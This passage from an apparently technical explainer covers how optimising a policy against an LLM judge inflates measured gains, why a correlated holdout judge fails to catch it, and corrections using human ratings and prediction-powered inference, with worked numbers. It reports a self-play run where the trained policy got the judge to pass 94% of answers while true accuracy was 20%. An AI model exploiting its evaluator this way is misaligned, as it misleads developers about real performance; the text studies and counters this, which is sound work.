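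Splitting the sample doesn't help, because a second line fitted to separate data has the same slope and makes the same false prediction. New data can remove an error caused by chance in the old data, but this error comes from fitting a straight line to a relationship that isn't linear. The paper expresses the bias as the average of prediction minus true outcome over the new policy's choices. That average is small on the original data and very large at the point the optimiser picks.

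In the running example, the equivalent is a second judge that repeats all of the training judge's persistent error. Then c is 0.6 and the holdout score is 2.00, the same as scoring again with the training judge.

More flexible models have a similar problem. Developers usually constrain them to prevent overfitting, but the constraints distort predictions where data are sparse, and the paper proves that an optimiser can exploit this distortion. It also simulates assigning refugees to cities when no assignment improves on chance. The standard method still estimated a gain in employment of about 60%, in line with published figures of 22% to 75%. The paper doesn't study language models, but reward models also have to extrapolate from limited data, so the same risk probably applies to them.

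The remedy is to average the model's predictions for the new policy, then correct that average using the model's errors on cases with known outcomes. Each error is weighted by the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice, divided by the probability under the policy that collected the data. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the data-collecting policy's probabilities are known and the new policy was learned from separate data. In preference training, the weights are unnecessary because a developer can sample responses from the trained policy and ask people to rate them.

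### Correcting the judge with human ratings

The developer should first choose an accurate judge that has its own instructions and comes from a different model family than the policy, the training judge, and any model that supplied the training judge's labels. The developer should make this choice before seeing any gains, because picking the judge that gives the best result would be another round of selection.

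The second step is to estimate c, using several of the trained policy's responses to each prompt. People rate the responses without knowing the judges' scores, and both judges score them. The developer then regresses the holdout score minus the human rating on the training judge's score, within prompts. The slope estimates c/Var(J₁), which is 0.15 in the running example. The developer subtracts the human rating only from the holdout score. Subtracting it from both judges' scores and taking the covariance of the results would make c look too large, because any mistake in the rating would enter both differences.

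With 300 human ratings whose error variance is 1, the slope has a 95% margin of about ±0.11. The remaining inflation for best-of-16 could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The estimate is good enough to identify a holdout judge that shares most of the training judge's errors, but too rough for a precise correction. The slope also can't be estimated if the training judge gives almost every response the top score, as happened in Liu and colleagues' runs.

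The third step corrects the holdout judge's average directly, with a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores responses from both policies on many prompts, and people rate responses from both on a smaller random sample. Then:

corrected gain = judge's gain on all prompts − (judge's gain − human gain) on the rated prompts

The term in brackets estimates the holdout judge's inflation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corresponding estimate for pass/fail verdicts is unbiased at any sample size, provided the two sets of items are independent. Adding more judge scores reduces the variance without bringing back the bias (*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). Errors shared between the judges don't matter here, because the correction compares the holdout judge with human ratings,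 but any bias in those ratings remains.

The correction can add more noise than it removes, so a refined version multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ between 0 and 1. Let d_H and d_J be the differences between the two policies' responses to a prompt, as rated by people and by the judge. With n rated prompts and N others that only the judge scores:

corrected gain = average d_H on the rated prompts + λ · (average d_J on the others − average d_J on the rated prompts)

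variance = Var(d_H − λ·d_J)/n + λ² · Var(d_J)/N

Suppose the holdout judge's errors and the raters' errors each have variance 1, and the developer has 200 rated prompts and 2,000 unrated ones. Human ratings alone give a 95% margin of error of ±0.28. Adding the judge's scores at full weight widens it to ±0.30, but a weight of 0.5 narrows it to ±0.25. That modest improvement is equivalent to rating about 58 more prompts. Kohli cites a proof that no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

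Suppose the gain on the 2,000 prompts is 1.97 when measured with the holdout judge. On the 200 prompts that people rated, the gain is 2.10 by the holdout judge's scores and 1.60 by the human ratings. With λ = 0.5, the corrected gain is 1.60 + 0.5 × (1.97 − 2.10) = 1.54. The developer should report it with its interval, 1.29 to 1.79, which excludes both the holdout judge's 1.97 and the training judge's 2.42.

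The ratings have to cover the trained policy's responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers another correction for pass/fail verdicts, based on how often the judge passes correct and incorrect answers. It works on new data as long as those two rates stay the same, but training against a judge changes them. In the self-play experiment, the judge initially passed 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, and after training it passed 94% of all answers. Using the initial rates, the correction would estimate the trained policy's accuracy at (0.94 − 0.65)/(0.96 − 0.65), or more than 90%, but its true accuracy was 20%.

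Very small samples of human ratings are risky too, because prediction-powered inference can then do worse than human labels alone. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* therefore doesn't report judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 labels. In the paper's simulations, tests on corrected scores kept false positives near the intended rate, even when the judges were both biased and noisy, while tests on uncorrected scores often found differences that didn't exist. Fifteen labels is a minimum for a valid test, but estimating a gain takes far more, since 15 rated prompts in the running example would leave a margin of about ±0.9.
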